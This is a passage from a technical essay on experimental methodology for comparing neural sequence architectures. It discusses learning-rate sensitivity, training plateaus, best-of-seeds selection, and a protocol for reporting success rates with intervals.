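Relying on a few training runs is a serious problem in comparisons of Transformers with recurrent models. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models on recall and copying with many different learning rates, in more than 3,000 runs that took about 20,000 GPU hours. Two-layer attention models solved multi-query recall across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and nearly perfectly within a narrow range.

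The learning rates tested in *Zoology* could miss that window. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran its code with the original rates and then with a finer set. With the finer set, Mamba solved recall on sequences much longer than the width of its vectors. Its apparent memory limit was therefore at least partly a failure of training. Hyena, however, still did much worse than attention in narrow models.

Tuning the learning rate alone may not make a comparison fair. On the copying task, a 24-layer Mamba model scored 16%, while a 12-layer one with wider layers scored 100%. Both had about 150 million parameters, as did the Transformer they were compared with. A researcher who matched parameter counts by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba can't copy.

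The indirect indexing experiment also used a single learning rate, but all its models were Transformers. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's copying test, the Transformer used RoPE and succeeded at a wide range of learning rates. This makes it somewhat less likely that a badly chosen rate explains RoPE's 11%. But copying is easier for RoPE, and a rate that works for copying may work poorly for indirect indexing.

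### Stopping on a plateau

When training stops after a fixed number of steps, a model that learns more slowly can appear less capable. Suppose each run has a small, constant chance of leaving the plateau at every step, and the average wait is 50,000 steps for model A and 200,000 for model B. Their success rates then depend heavily on when training stops.

| Training steps | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
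|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 39% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99% |

After 100,000 steps, model A looks much more capable than model B, but after a million steps they perform almost equally well. Running more seeds would give a more accurate estimate of the success rates at 100,000 steps, but it wouldn't show that B only needs more training.

Zuhri and colleagues stopped each run after at most 12,500 steps, and earlier only if the validation loss was already very low. A zero in *Tasklets* could therefore mean that a design learns slowly rather than that it can't learn the task. The variable-binding model of Wu and colleagues only began to leave its long plateau around step 14,000, though steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and batch sizes differ.

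Altabaa and colleagues found that their Transformers couldn't fit even the training data for parity. They attribute this to an optimization barrier, not to a limit on what the architecture can express. More seeds and longer training are both worth trying on such a task before anyone concludes that the model can't do it.

### Reporting the best run

Selecting the best run also means that a result shows whether a model can learn a task, rather than how reliably it does. Altabaa and colleagues required only one successful seed out of five. This is sensible for testing theories of what Transformers can do, because one success refutes the claim that a task is impossible. But a model that succeeds in only 10% of runs has a 41% chance of meeting that standard.

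Their length-generalization experiment gave each task even more chances, with five seeds for each of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding. Over 135 runs, a 1% success rate gives a 74% chance of at least one success. The extra runs also make failures more informative, because if all 135 fail, the average success rate across the 27 combinations is probably below 3%.

Zuhri and colleagues trained each design once at each of three learning rates (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01), always with seed 42, and reported the run with the lowest validation loss. This protects designs from a single bad learning rate, but the rates are a factor of ten apart, so they could miss a narrow range in which a design trains well. It also favours designs that tolerate many rates. Suppose a run at a suitable rate succeeds half the time. A design that works with all three rates then has an 87.5% chance of at least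 one success, compared with 50% for a design that works with only one.

| Study | What the researchers report | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | mean of three seeds at one learning rate | the average result of one recipe |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | mean of three seeds at the best learning rate | the average result after careful tuning |
| Zuhri and colleagues | best of three learning rates, one seed each | the best result of a short search |
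| Altabaa and colleagues | whether any of five seeds succeeds | whether training can find a solution at all |

Each of these is reasonable to measure, but numbers from different rows aren't comparable. Agarwal and colleagues found such a mismatch in the Atari results. One algorithm, CURL, appeared to beat another, DER, partly because CURL's score came from a procedure that took a maximum. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

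How much selecting the best runs distorts a score depends on how the runs vary. For the smaller BERT model in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. When runs split into successes and failures, the best run has solved the task and its high score will hold up on new questions, but readers don't learn how many runs failed.

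### A reporting protocol

To find out whether PoPE learns indirect indexing more reliably than RoPE, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. **Define success before training.** A threshold of 90% is a natural choice, because Altabaa and colleagues and Zuhri and colleagues already use it. If many runs end close to the threshold, success and failure are not a good description of the results, and the full distribution matters more.

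2. **Tune both models equally.** Try the same number of learning rates for each, spaced by a factor of two or three, with a few seeds at each rate. If the best rate is at the end of the range, extend the range. Then set these runs aside and use new seeds for the comparison, so that a rate chosen partly by luck gets no credit for that luck.

3. **Train at least 20 new seeds per model.** This is affordable for small tasks. At seven minutes per run, 20 seeds for every design and task in *Tasklets* would take about 900 hours on one consumer graphics card. Researchers could save most of that by adding seeds only for the comparisons that matter to their conclusions.

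4. **Plot every run.** A dot for each final accuracy shows at once whether the runs form one cluster or two. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest also highlighting the training curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which is useful when there are too many curves to follow.

5. **Report the success rate with an interval.** If PoPE succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and RoPE in 10, the exact 95% intervals would be 68% to 99% and 27% to 73%. These overlap slightly, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.014, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference. The accuracy of the successful runs belongs in a separate column. A study that compares many encodings also needs a stricter threshold, because six encodings make 15 pairs and each pair is another chance of a false alarm.

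6. **Report the time to success.** Record the step at which each run first reaches 90%, and plot the share of runs that have succeeded by each step. Runs that never succeed must stay in the total. In the example of three runs that took off after 60,000, 90,000 and 130,000 steps, leaving out the unfinished one would give an average of 75,000 steps instead of 93,000. If the curves are still rising when training ends, the budget was too short to compare final success rates.

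7. **Pair seeds only if the runs share something.** Using seed 42 for both a Transformer and an LSTM doesn't give them corresponding starting weights. Zhao and colleagues note that this is true even of two sizes of the same model. RoPE and PoPE models can have nearly identical weights, so researchers could start both from the same values and show them the same examples in the same order. In a test of paired runs, only the pairs with different outcomes count. If PoPE alone succeeded in eight pairs and RoPE alone in none, the p-value would be 0.008. Pairing makes a comparison more sensitive only if the shared weights or data affect whether both models succeed, which researchers can check by seeing whether the two tend to fail on the same seeds.
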